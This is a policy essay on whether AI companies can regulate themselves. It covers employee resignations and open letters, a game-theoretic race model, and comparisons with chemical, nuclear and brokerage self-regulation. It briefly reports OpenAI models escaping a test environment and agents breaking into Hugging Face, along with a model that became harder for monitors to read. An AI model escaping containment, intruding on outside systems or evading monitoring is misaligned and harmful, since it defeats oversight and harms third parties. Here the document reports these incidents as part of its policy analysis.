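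| Resignation | Salary, unvested shares and access to information | Removes skills from the company and may attract attention |
| Refusal to work for a company | A well-paid job, often with more computing power | Makes hiring slower and more expensive |
| Protest | A few hours, or more for people who risk arrest | Embarrasses the company in front of customers, recruits and investors |

Staff can put strong pressure on a company by threatening to resign together, as OpenAI's did in November 2023. After the board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned and the directors resigned. Altman was back within a week, and most of the directors left. In this case staff pressure weakened a safeguard, because the board was supposed to be able to overrule the company's commercial interests.

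A smaller group can win on a narrower issue. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and some resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it withdrew that promise in 2025.

Refusing to apply for a job at an AI company has less effect, because the companies have plenty of applicants. It matters more when the person refusing is one of the few who have experience training or testing frontier models.

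Whistleblowers can lose a lot of money. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he gave up shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth rather than sign an agreement never to criticise the company. After journalists reported on these agreements, OpenAI stopped using them and released former staff from most of them. This is probably the clearest example of former employees changing a frontier developer's policy. A critic's forum post, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, alleges that Anthropic had similar clauses in its severance agreements and dropped them only after the criticism of OpenAI.

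Fortune reported that Kokotajlo also described a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI. Dismissals could have a similar effect. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026) mentions reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. California's SB 53 now protects staff who manage the most serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger internally or to the authorities, but it does not give them the same protection if they go to a journalist.

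### Four public statements

| Statement | Demand | Signatories | Traceable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Over 1,000 at first, later tens of thousands, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk | No developer paused; Musk announced xAI four months later |
| Statement on extinction risk, May 2023 | Treat the risk as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war | Hundreds of researchers and public figures, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | The president of the European Commission quoted it in a major speech that September |
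| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it | More than 100,000 people, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton | None known at any company |
| Statement on Anthropic, November 2026 | Reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power" | About 430 by the next evening, over 1,000 within a week | None visible; Anthropic went public the next day |

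The pause letter made the most specific demand of companies and brought the idea of a pause to public attention. Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, was among the first signatories. Fortune (2023) reported that two months later he called the companies' competitive strategy "unhealthy".

The extinction statement had a more modest aim, which the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* describes as opening up discussion and creating "common knowledge" that many experts took the danger seriously. A researcher who privately worried about extinction could now see that hundreds of others did too, and say so with less risk to their reputation. The heads of three frontier developers could sign because the statement called for no specific action from them.

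Few AI company employees signed the call for a ban on superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counted six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI, none of them company leaders. It found no signatories at Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Peng Zhang, the chief executive of the Chinese developer Z.ai, signed, but there is no evidence that the company changed its plans as a result.

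Employees were much more willing to sign a milder letter in July 2026, after two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment. More than 1,100 people at frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). They included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. By late July, the letter's public list had 1,134 signatories, including 533 at Anthropic and 330 at OpenAI. The incident may explain some of the increase, but the letter also asked less of the companies than a ban would have. Almost a quarter of the signatories stayed anonymous, so many employees apparently still thought signing could harm them.

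*The MisAnthropic Statement* of November 2026 accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that served its own interests. Combs (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* that critics also said the company had retreated on its promises about regulation.

The signatories agreed about Anthropic but held opposing views on AI development. They included the leaders of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, and Guillaume Verdon, who promotes faster development as "Beff Jezos". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) also names Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had broken into. None of the early signatories listed a current job at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Such a broad coalition is hard to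 dismiss as one faction, but its members could not have agreed on what Anthropic should do instead, and the statement proposes no alternative.

The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced the statement on 18 November, just before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) reported that more than 100 people protested outside the company's San Francisco headquarters the next day. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems by themselves. Investors nevertheless valued Anthropic at about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision.

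### Agreements between scientists

Researchers at rival companies sometimes publish a joint position even when their employers have no formal agreement. In July 2025 more than 40 researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it for signs of misbehaviour. The paper warned that some kinds of training could make this reasoning less readable or less honest. It recommended that developers measure how well they can monitor each model, publish the results, and take them into account when deciding on training and release.

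OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its previous model, which is the kind of reporting the paper asked for. The company might have measured this anyway, since some of its own researchers had worked on the subject. It released Astra despite the result, so the shared position may have helped outsiders learn about a problem without preventing it.

Scientists have reached agreements across national borders too. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together Chinese and Western researchers. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants including Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao agreed on five red lines. They said that no AI system should be able to:

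- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out serious cyberattacks by itself
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could do any of these things

The participants could not commit their governments or any AI company. GPT-6 Astra, which produced a working attack on a browser without human ideas, has probably approached or crossed the fourth red line. The agreement still shows that leading Chinese and Western scientists can settle on the same list of dangers, which would help if their governments ever negotiated.

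Some scientists have since asked for binding rules. In October 2026, 400 of them, including Hinton and Bengio, called for an international AI regulator and for companies to make AI security breaches public, according to Nichols (2026) in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*.

### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic in capabilities research rather than on a safety team, working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his announcement, in which he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He thought many people at OpenAI had not fully taken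 in the danger, while people at Anthropic understood it but believed they had to win the race because nobody else would act responsibly.

He left two months before his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). This made it harder to accuse him of exaggerating AI's power to raise Anthropic's value. However, as a critic complained in Fortune (2026), he offered no emails, screenshots or specific examples of executives ignoring a warning, so his post was closer to testimony about what colleagues believed than to a disclosure of wrongdoing.

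Some of those colleagues confirmed what Coxon had said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes Samuel Marks, another research lead there, who thought that senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones. Both still worked for Anthropic, so they had more to lose by agreeing with Coxon than an outsider would.

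More than 100 million people viewed Coxon's post within days, by the platform's count. Jan Leike's similar resignation post from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million. Lichtenberg suggests that public anger about data centres had made people more receptive, and that a claim can spread simply because people keep seeing it. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore not evidence that he was right.

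Politicians also responded quickly. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, was working on legislation to pause AI development. Four days after the post, Dario Amodei published his plan for slower progress and promised to admit outside evaluators. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, observe that the executives' calls for a slowdown drew further attention to the subject. The September accord followed on the 29th.

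Coxon probably affected the timing of these events more than their substance. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and the employees' July letter had already put a slowdown on the agenda, and Altman had publicly voiced alarm a few days before the resignation. Coxon's influence on Anthropic's share prospectus is also uncertain. After the resignation, the investor Azeem Azhar wrote that an honest company would have to mention the extinction risk in its prospectus, as SiliconANGLE reported. The prospectus did warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but securities law requires companies to disclose serious risks, so the warning might have appeared anyway.

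### David Robinson leaves OpenAI

David Robinson had led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). On 3 October he announced in *The Atlantic* that he was leaving after three and a half years because the company's culture was "broken".

Robinson's criticism was more specific than Coxon's. OpenAI releases products, looks for problems, then improves its safeguards. Robinson argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing as systems became more capable. He wanted frontier developers to work like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with several layers of backup and slow, careful planning. He also thought the debate should go beyond particular rules or new laws to the culture of the companies (Сизов, 2026, *Співробітник служби безпеки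 OpenAI звільняється, стверджуючи, що культура компанії «порушена»*).

That makes his demand hard to check. An outsider can find out whether a company has hired an auditor, but not easily whether its staff feel able to delay a launch. OpenAI replied that it was continuing to strengthen its safety and security practices. It has since extended its monitoring to every reinforcement learning run of its most capable models and let in outside evaluators. It isn't clear that Robinson's departure led to either change, because METR and Redwood Research had already found the gaps in monitoring, and Altman had made his promise about evaluators before Robinson left.

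### Whether safety-minded staff should leave

On 8 October Bengio published an open letter to AI researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He admitted that he had once played down the dangers himself because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. He made three main arguments for leaving:

- Safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the goal of getting the next model ready to ship.
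- No company or country is prepared to build advanced AI safely, so it does not help to argue that a more responsible one must get there first.
- Researchers have somewhere else to go. His own non-profit, LawZero, is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and the governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to the work.

Bengio is recruiting, so he has an interest in persuading people to move. *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, the introduction to an interview with him, mentions critics who doubt that his alternative design is technically sound and expect the leading companies to advance too fast for it to matter.

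The first argument for staying, which Bengio concedes, is that company staff have far more information and resources than the public. They can argue against a launch beforehand or help shape a model during its development. Joe Carlsmith, who had studied the risk of AI systems seeking power, joined Anthropic in 2025 to help design Claude's character, as he explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). Many safety researchers also fear that less conscientious people would replace them if they left, according to *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026).

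Staying at a company does not guarantee influence, though. Leike led a safety team at OpenAI, and when he left he wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). OpenAI has since moved safety staff into its research organisation. According to The Next Web, the company says this involves them in decisions about a model from the start, while critics say it gives them less independence to delay a product. People who stay may also get used to the situation. Coxon described colleagues who had accepted that the race would happen and only tried to make their own part of it as safe as possible.

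The case for leaving depends largely on what the person does and who would replace them. If all the full-time safety staff in Olson's estimate left, the four companies would keep almost 97% of their employees and could continue building models with much less internal criticism. Experienced safety researchers are also hard to replace. The case is therefore stronger for capabilities researchers like Coxon, whose work directly speeds up the race, although companies can replace many of them.

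What researchers do after leaving a company also matters. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI largely because they thought it did not take safety seriously enough, and they created one of its strongest competitors. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR, an evaluator, shortly before Coxon resigned. He argued that politicians would not support limits on AI progress while only the companies could see how fast it was going. Moving to an evaluator keeps a researcher's expertise in use and eases the shortage of evaluators, as long as the companies keep giving evaluators access.

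## Whether self-regulation can be enough

Self-regulation is probably not enough to prevent the worst harms from AI. A company in a close race gains by being a little less careful than its rivals, and in other industries self-regulation has worked best when a government agency backed it. Voluntary rules are still useful, because companies can change them quickly and legislators can copy the ones that work. Some company heads and politicians think new laws would do more harm than good, and governments have weaknesses too, including slow lawmaking and poorly defined powers.

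### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of teams competing to develop the first very powerful AI. It works as follows:

1. Each team has a capability, *c*, which is a random number between 0 and µ. A high µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
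3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

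The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. In a simple example, two teams, A and B, have µ = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's.

- If both take full precautions, each wins half the time and the AI is always safe. Each team's expected value is 0.5.
- If A lowers its safety level to 0.9, it wins 59.5% of the time. Its expected value rises to 0.595 × 0.9 = 0.536, so the cut pays.
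- B responds with a cut of its own, and both continue until they reach 0.5. Each team's expected value is now 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
- If A went down to 0.4, its expected value would be 0.595 × 0.4 = 0.238. Further cuts no longer pay, so both teams stop.

The chance of disaster is now 50%, and both teams are half as well off as when they started. With *n* teams, the formula for this case is *s* = µ ÷ (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1. The table applies the model's formulas to other cases.

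| What teams know | Two teams, µ = 1, *e* = 1 | Skill matters more (µ = 2) | Less enmity (*e* = 0.5) | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 33% | 56% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 42% | 83% |

*Chance of disaster. Each of the last three columns changes one thing from the first.*

The least intuitive result is that disaster is most likely when every team's capability is public knowledge. The leading team can then be only as careful as its lead allows. With *e* = 1, a team that leads by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster.

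The extra information in the model is about the teams' capabilities, and the teams cannot check one another's precautions or sign an agreement. Outside evaluators can also confirm that a rival is being careful, information that companies would need for an agreement. The model's result is therefore not necessarily an argument against letting outsiders report on what companies can do.

### How realistic the model is

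The model exaggerates the danger in some ways. With *e* = 1, a team considers a disaster no worse than a rival's success, although a disaster could kill the people who run the company. The model also assumes a single race with one winner, whereas AI companies release new systems every few months and can respond to what their rivals did last time. In *AI arms race*, a discussion of the model on LessWrong, one commenter objected that developers need some safety for their systems to work at all. Few customers would pay for an agent that deletes their files. That gives companies a reason to fix common faults, but less reason to look for rare ones that customers may never notice.

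In other ways the model is too optimistic. It assumes that each team knows how safe its own AI is, which is doubtful given the companies' trouble with their own danger thresholds. It also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, and only with a finished AI. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before OpenAI had released the AI.

The model is therefore more useful for comparing situations than for forecasting percentages. It can also show what a regulator would change, which the LessWrong discussion suggested exploring. Suppose a regulator could enforce a minimum safety level of 0.9 in the first two-team example. Both teams would like to go lower, so both would stay at the minimum. The chance of disaster would fall from 50% to 10%, and each team's chance of being first with a safe AI would rise from 25% to 45%. Both teams would gain from a rule that restricts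 them both, which may be one reason some AI companies ask for regulation.

The rule works less well if it misses someone. Add a third team that ignores the minimum, and let *d* be how far its safety level is below 0.9. Its chance of winning is (1 − *d*³) ÷ 3 + *d*, and it does best when *d* is about 0.26, which gives a safety level of 0.64. It then wins about 59% of the time:

chance of disaster = 0.59 × 0.36 + 0.41 × 0.10 = 25%

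That is much worse than 10%, but much better than the 67% that three teams would face with no rule. Even the two careful teams benefit, because each has a 19% chance of being first with a safe AI, compared with 11% under no rule. But the careless team has a 38% chance, so each careful team would be tempted to copy it. An agreement that covers only some developers can reduce the danger, but it is likely to break down unless something stops its members from leaving.

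### When rivals cooperate anyway

Companies sometimes cooperate without a regulator. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) set out five conditions that make this more likely. All three worked at OpenAI at the time, so they had an interest in showing that companies could cooperate, but their reasoning is easy to check. The examples in the table are recent.

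| Condition | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each company expects the others to cooperate | Outside evaluators confirm that a rival keeps its promises |
| Shared upside | Companies gain a lot if they all cooperate | Everyone has more time for safety research |
| Low exposure | A company loses little if it cooperates alone | Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model in research, not several months |
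| Low advantage | A company gains little by racing while others are careful | Large customers refuse to buy from a careless developer |
| Shared downside | Companies lose a lot if nobody cooperates | One bad accident turns the public against the whole industry |

A company should cooperate if doing so has a higher expected value than racing. Let *p* be the probability that its rival cooperates. In the earlier example of two developers deciding whether to slow down, a company got 3 points if both slowed down, 1 if it slowed down alone, 4 if it raced alone and 2 if both raced. The comparison is:

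- slowing down: 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*
- racing: 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p*

Racing is better by one point however much the company trusts its rival. Suppose customers punish a company that races alone, which reduces the value of racing alone from 4 points to 2. Racing is then worth 2 points whatever the rival does, and slowing down is better if *p* is above 50%. If both companies also come to believe that an all-out race is more dangerous than they thought, and worth only 1 point, racing is worth 1 + *p*. Slowing down is then better at any level of trust above zero.

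Voluntary cooperation can work in theory, and some of the conditions for it have improved. Several company heads now say publicly that an unrestrained race would be bad for everyone. Cooperation is also easier among companies that deal with one another repeatedly, since each can take a small step and see whether the others respond. But Askell and colleagues warn that very fast progress could make the race more like a game played only once, with little time to build trust or retaliate. Amodei fears that a dangerous group of agents could appear within 6 to 12 months, which suggests that the companies may have few chances left to do either.

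The analysis also simplifies the choice, since a company can cooperate partly or neglect safety unintentionally, and its rivals may be unable to tell whether it broke an agreement. Askell and colleagues add that the ordinary reasons to make a safe product are weaker for AI. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a model is, much of the harm would fall on people who never bought it, and a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets. They think drug companies avoid a similar race to the bottom because regulation, liability and customers already make unsafe products expensive.

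### What happened in other industries

Chemical companies provide the best-studied test of self-regulation without penalties. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. Nash found that trade associations generally impose environmental codes where citizens and governments think an industry is unsafe or can't be trusted.

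The American trade association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. All of its roughly 180 members had to adopt ten principles and six codes, covering more than 100 management practices. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* describes several features of the programme that resemble those of today's AI safety frameworks. The codes required companies to have a programme for reducing waste, for example, but didn't specify how much waste to cut. Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress, and no outsider had to check the assessment. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member but had never done so.

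Economists expect such a programme to attract the wrong members and fail to change them. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes three problems. Companies with poor records join to improve their image (adverse selection), members promise more than they do because nobody checks (moral hazard), and others benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing (free riding). *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994) had already identified collective action problems in Responsible Care. Defenders replied that embarrassment, new professional norms and the exchange of good methods could change companies without penalties. The association arranged thousands of meetings a year, partly so that leading companies could pressure the laggards.

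The results favour the economists. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. In data on 3,278 American plants from 1988 to 2001, plants whose owners belonged to Responsible Care released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants whose owners did not. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference was equivalent to roughly four years of progress. These figures describe the programme before 2002, when it did not require outside certification.

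The nuclear industry had more success. American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. INPO inspects plants and spreads good practice. If an operator ignores it, INPO can go to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors. By the time of King and Lenox's study, about 20 years after INPO was founded, it had done this twice, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. Such referrals were rare, but every operator knew they could happen.

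Brokerage has the strongest penalties of the three, because a broker who dislikes FINRA's rules cannot simply leave and stay in business.

| | Responsible Care (before 2002) | INPO | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanction | Expulsion in theory, never used | Pressure from other operators; a report to the regulator | Fines, suspension, a ban from the business |
| Government behind it | None with a formal role | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Securities and Exchange Commission, plus compulsory membership |
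| Result | About 16% more toxic pollution than at comparable plants | Far fewer unplanned reactor shutdowns since the early 1980s, but federal rules also became stricter | Hundreds of people punished in a typical year; its effect on fraud is hard to isolate |

Only the chemical industry offers a good comparison between members and non-members. Every American nuclear operator belongs to INPO and brokers must belong to FINRA, so neither industry has similar companies outside the organization to compare with members. Government backing does not guarantee success. Bernard Madoff's firm belonged to FINRA and its predecessor for decades while he ran one of the largest frauds in history.

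When INPO began, most nuclear operators were local monopolies, so a company that shut a reactor for repairs did not lose customers to a rival. AI companies, like chemical companies, do compete for customers. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, and cheating is easier to notice in a small group. A very large company may also gain so much from its industry's good reputation that it will pay to protect that reputation even if others do not, as King and Lenox suggest DuPont did.

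Andrew King, one of the two researchers, later said in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the better programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. He said they also have impartial checks, often by third parties, and give members a forum for changing the rules. AI companies now have plenty of outside pressure, and some have impartial evaluators, but nobody has both the evidence and the power to punish a company that fails.

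### The case that voluntary rules are enough

Supporters of voluntary rules argue that the people who build AI understand it best and can act fastest. OpenAI tightened security around GPT-6 Astra within days of suspecting that it had reached the Critical level. Anthropic has revised its safety policy five times this year. A legislature could hardly act that quickly, and a law that required the wrong test could tie up companies' scarce experts for years.

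Among the company heads, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang come closest to this position. Zuckerberg thinks liability already makes companies careful. Huang would accept some law. According to *Regulate the products* (Stanciuc, 2026), he argued at a meeting with King Charles in September that lawmakers should regulate the products companies sell. President Trump opposes new restrictions because he thinks they would help China overtake the United States.

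Writers at the Cato Institute are more wary of government than enthusiastic about companies. Frazier (2026), in *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI*, would allow new forms of governance only where a clear market failure holds back AI adoption or research, or where legal uncertainty prevents important development. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, warns that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and could threaten constitutionally protected expression.

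The argument from speed is strong, but companies can weaken their own rules as quickly as they improve them. Anthropic didn't need anyone's permission to drop its promise of an unconditional pause. Huang's proposal would miss some of the most serious dangers, since the model that broke into Hugging Face was not yet a product. Frazier's test has a similar gap, because an accident that harms bystanders is a market failure even if it doesn't slow AI adoption. Trump's objection about China also applies to a voluntary slowdown, unless Chinese companies slow down too.

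### Voluntary rules as a step towards law

Voluntary rules can also help governments write better laws. Companies try out a practice, outsiders learn which parts work, and legislators then make those parts compulsory. When companies made their promises to the White House in 2023, GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* said it was too early to tell whether they would contribute to regulation or block it. There is now some evidence that they can contribute to it.

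| Voluntary practice | Law or proposal | What becomes compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | California's SB 53, in force | Large developers must publish a framework and follow it |
| Frameworks and outside evaluation | EU AI Act and its code of practice, in force | Developers must manage serious risks; following the code is one way to show that they do |
| Tests before release | MONITOR Act, a Senate bill | Developers would need approval to release an advanced model |
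| Evaluators inside companies | SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Developers would have to admit government evaluators |

The clearest example is SB 53, which lets companies design their own precautions but requires them to disclose the evidence and gives public bodies a way to check it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the law takes this approach because a government may fix bad rules in place if it acts too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if it waits. Legislators can use what they learn to write stricter rules later. New York and Illinois have already adopted similar frameworks.

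The EU's code of practice is halfway between a pledge and a law. A company can refuse to sign it, as Meta did in 2025, but must then show some other way that it meets the AI Act's requirements. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. A company that breaks the September accord faces no announced penalty, even though both texts call for outside evaluators.

In December 2026, the publication Transformer reported on three proposals for regulating frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties, and would let the government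 limit how fast capabilities grow. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but a bill would still normally need President Trump's signature.

A standards body could develop in the same way. In July, Demis Hassabis proposed one that could slow the industry down if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). The body the companies are now planning has no such power, though Congress could give it some, as it did for the stockbrokers' regulator.

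The main weakness of this approach is that a law based on an existing practice can keep that practice's faults. For example, companies still define their own danger thresholds under SB 53. Some practices may also become law too late or not at all. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, and three new versions of a frontier model could appear in that time.

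### The case that rules need enforcement

"No one thinks self-regulation is enough," Bill Gates said in a September interview, as reported in Geo News' *Bill Gates joins calls for AI safeguards, including legislation* (2026). Some people do think it is enough, but Gates wanted Congress to make safeguards and monitoring compulsory, and did not expect this to hold the industry back much. As a co-founder of Microsoft, he is unlikely to be hostile to technology companies.

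Nick Clegg, who used to run global affairs at Meta, similarly told a conference in Amsterdam that companies could not rely on "marking your own homework" for another 10 or 20 years (Constantin, 2026, *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework*). His argument was partly political. He saw the cancellation of many American data centre projects as a sign of public revolt, and thought the revolt would get worse without basic standards of transparency, testing and accountability for every company. He did not think these standards had to include tests before release.

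Governments outside the United States have gone further. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for compulsory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

*Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) applies the argument to outside evaluators. Karpf argues that Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors fails because banks face serious government penalties if they ignore their supervisors, while an AI company faces no such penalty if it ignores METR. The companies' patchy public record of keeping pledges and responding to evaluators gives this argument some support.

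But companies sometimes change what they do without enforcement. OpenAI stopped using its non-disparagement agreements after bad publicity, and delayed Astra under a framework that it could have rewritten. Anthropic took less than a day to fix a flaw that METR had found. In all three cases the company gave up relatively little. According to the theory, voluntary rules will fail when a company has to choose between safety and its position in the race, and no frontier developer has yet accepted a large and lasting loss of position for safety.

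### How voluntary rules could do harm

Some critics think voluntary rules are worse than nothing, because they delay laws or make companies look safer than they are. King and Lenox describe how this can happen. Without a common code, companies respond to public pressure differently, and outsiders can learn something from the differences. Once every company has signed the same code, careless companies are hard to tell from careful ones, an effect King and Lenox call a "smoke screen". A company that later has an accident can also cite the code as evidence that it followed normal practice.

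The chemical data fit this account but do not prove it, since members may have polluted more for other reasons. In AI, *The MisAnthropic Statement* makes a related accusation against one company when it complains about "safety branding". A weak pledge could have the same effect on an entire industry. All six signatories of the September accord can say they have an outside auditor, whatever the auditor finds.

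Voluntary rules may also make legislation less urgent. Askell and colleagues note that industries sometimes regulate themselves to prevent the government from doing so. The chemical association began in 1872 as a group that protected its members from harmful regulation. The AI companies' plan for their own standards body likewise gave the White House a reason to wait.

It is hard to know what would have happened without a voluntary body, but the alternative may have been nothing at all, because the White House had already failed to agree on a plan of its own. California cited the companies' existing frameworks when it passed its law. Voluntary rules are most likely to do harm if the companies that sign them also lobby against making them compulsory. The industry is divided on this. Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for national rules, while the heads of Meta and Nvidia helped to defeat the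 White House plan.

### What only government can add

Government can compel a company to do something it would rather not do. A court or a regulator with legal powers can demand documents that evaluators can only request. Government can also make the penalty for racing large enough that companies no longer need to trust one another to hold back.

A law also covers companies that refuse to sign a voluntary pledge. This may be its greatest advantage, because the least careful developer has the most to gain by not signing. A country can apply its rules to foreign companies that want to sell there, but it cannot easily control a model that someone trains abroad and publishes for anyone to download.

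Private organisations cannot fully protect people who disclose a danger. A company may promise not to punish its staff, but only law can give them protection that the company cannot withdraw. Competitors who share sensitive information have a similar problem, since no contract between them can rule out an antitrust case, though a clear exemption from Congress could.

Only governments can make binding agreements with other states. Chinese and Western scientists have settled on a list of red lines, but they can't require anyone to respect it or to let foreign inspectors into a data centre. The United States and China agreed to begin a dialogue on AI after President Xi's visit in September, a very early step that companies could not have taken for them.

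### What government does badly

Laws take a long time to write and can be out of date by the time they pass. Clegg called the EU AI Act a "dog's dinner" because the Commission proposed it before ChatGPT existed, and legislators then added rules for generative AI to a text designed for something else. He had warned members of the European Parliament at the time. Clegg spent years in European politics and later worked for a company the Act regulates, so he knows the process well but is not a neutral witness.

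Several governments may also write conflicting rules. Clegg complained that the EU has 27 national data protection authorities and that Germany alone has 17, all applying a law that predates generative AI. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, would accept a US federal framework for AI only if it replaced state laws, because a patchwork is costly and confusing. The three proposals in Congress would deliberately leave stronger state laws in place, because states have so far acted faster than Congress and a weak federal law that replaced SB 53 could leave the public with less protection.

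Regulators also lack information. Askell and colleagues point out that officials who cannot tell how risky a system is may be too strict or too lenient, and that badly designed rules can increase the risk to the public. AI companies can move to another country more easily than a chemical plant can, which may tempt governments to compete for them with weaker rules.

Officials can also end up judging their own work. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal testing for models with advanced cyber abilities. Once the government decides that a model qualifies, it asks the developer for up to 30 days of access before the model goes to selected partners. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, points out that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models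 meet it. The tests are also classified, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The order sets no public criteria for choosing the partners, which makes favouritism hard to rule out.

The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on AI companies for money, carry out independent assessments. It also proposes that the government publish its criteria for partners. Officials would still make the final decision. The assessments would add time and expense, but the centres already have secure facilities and staff experienced in cybersecurity. Developers could still refuse, because the order, like the September accord, relies on their consent.
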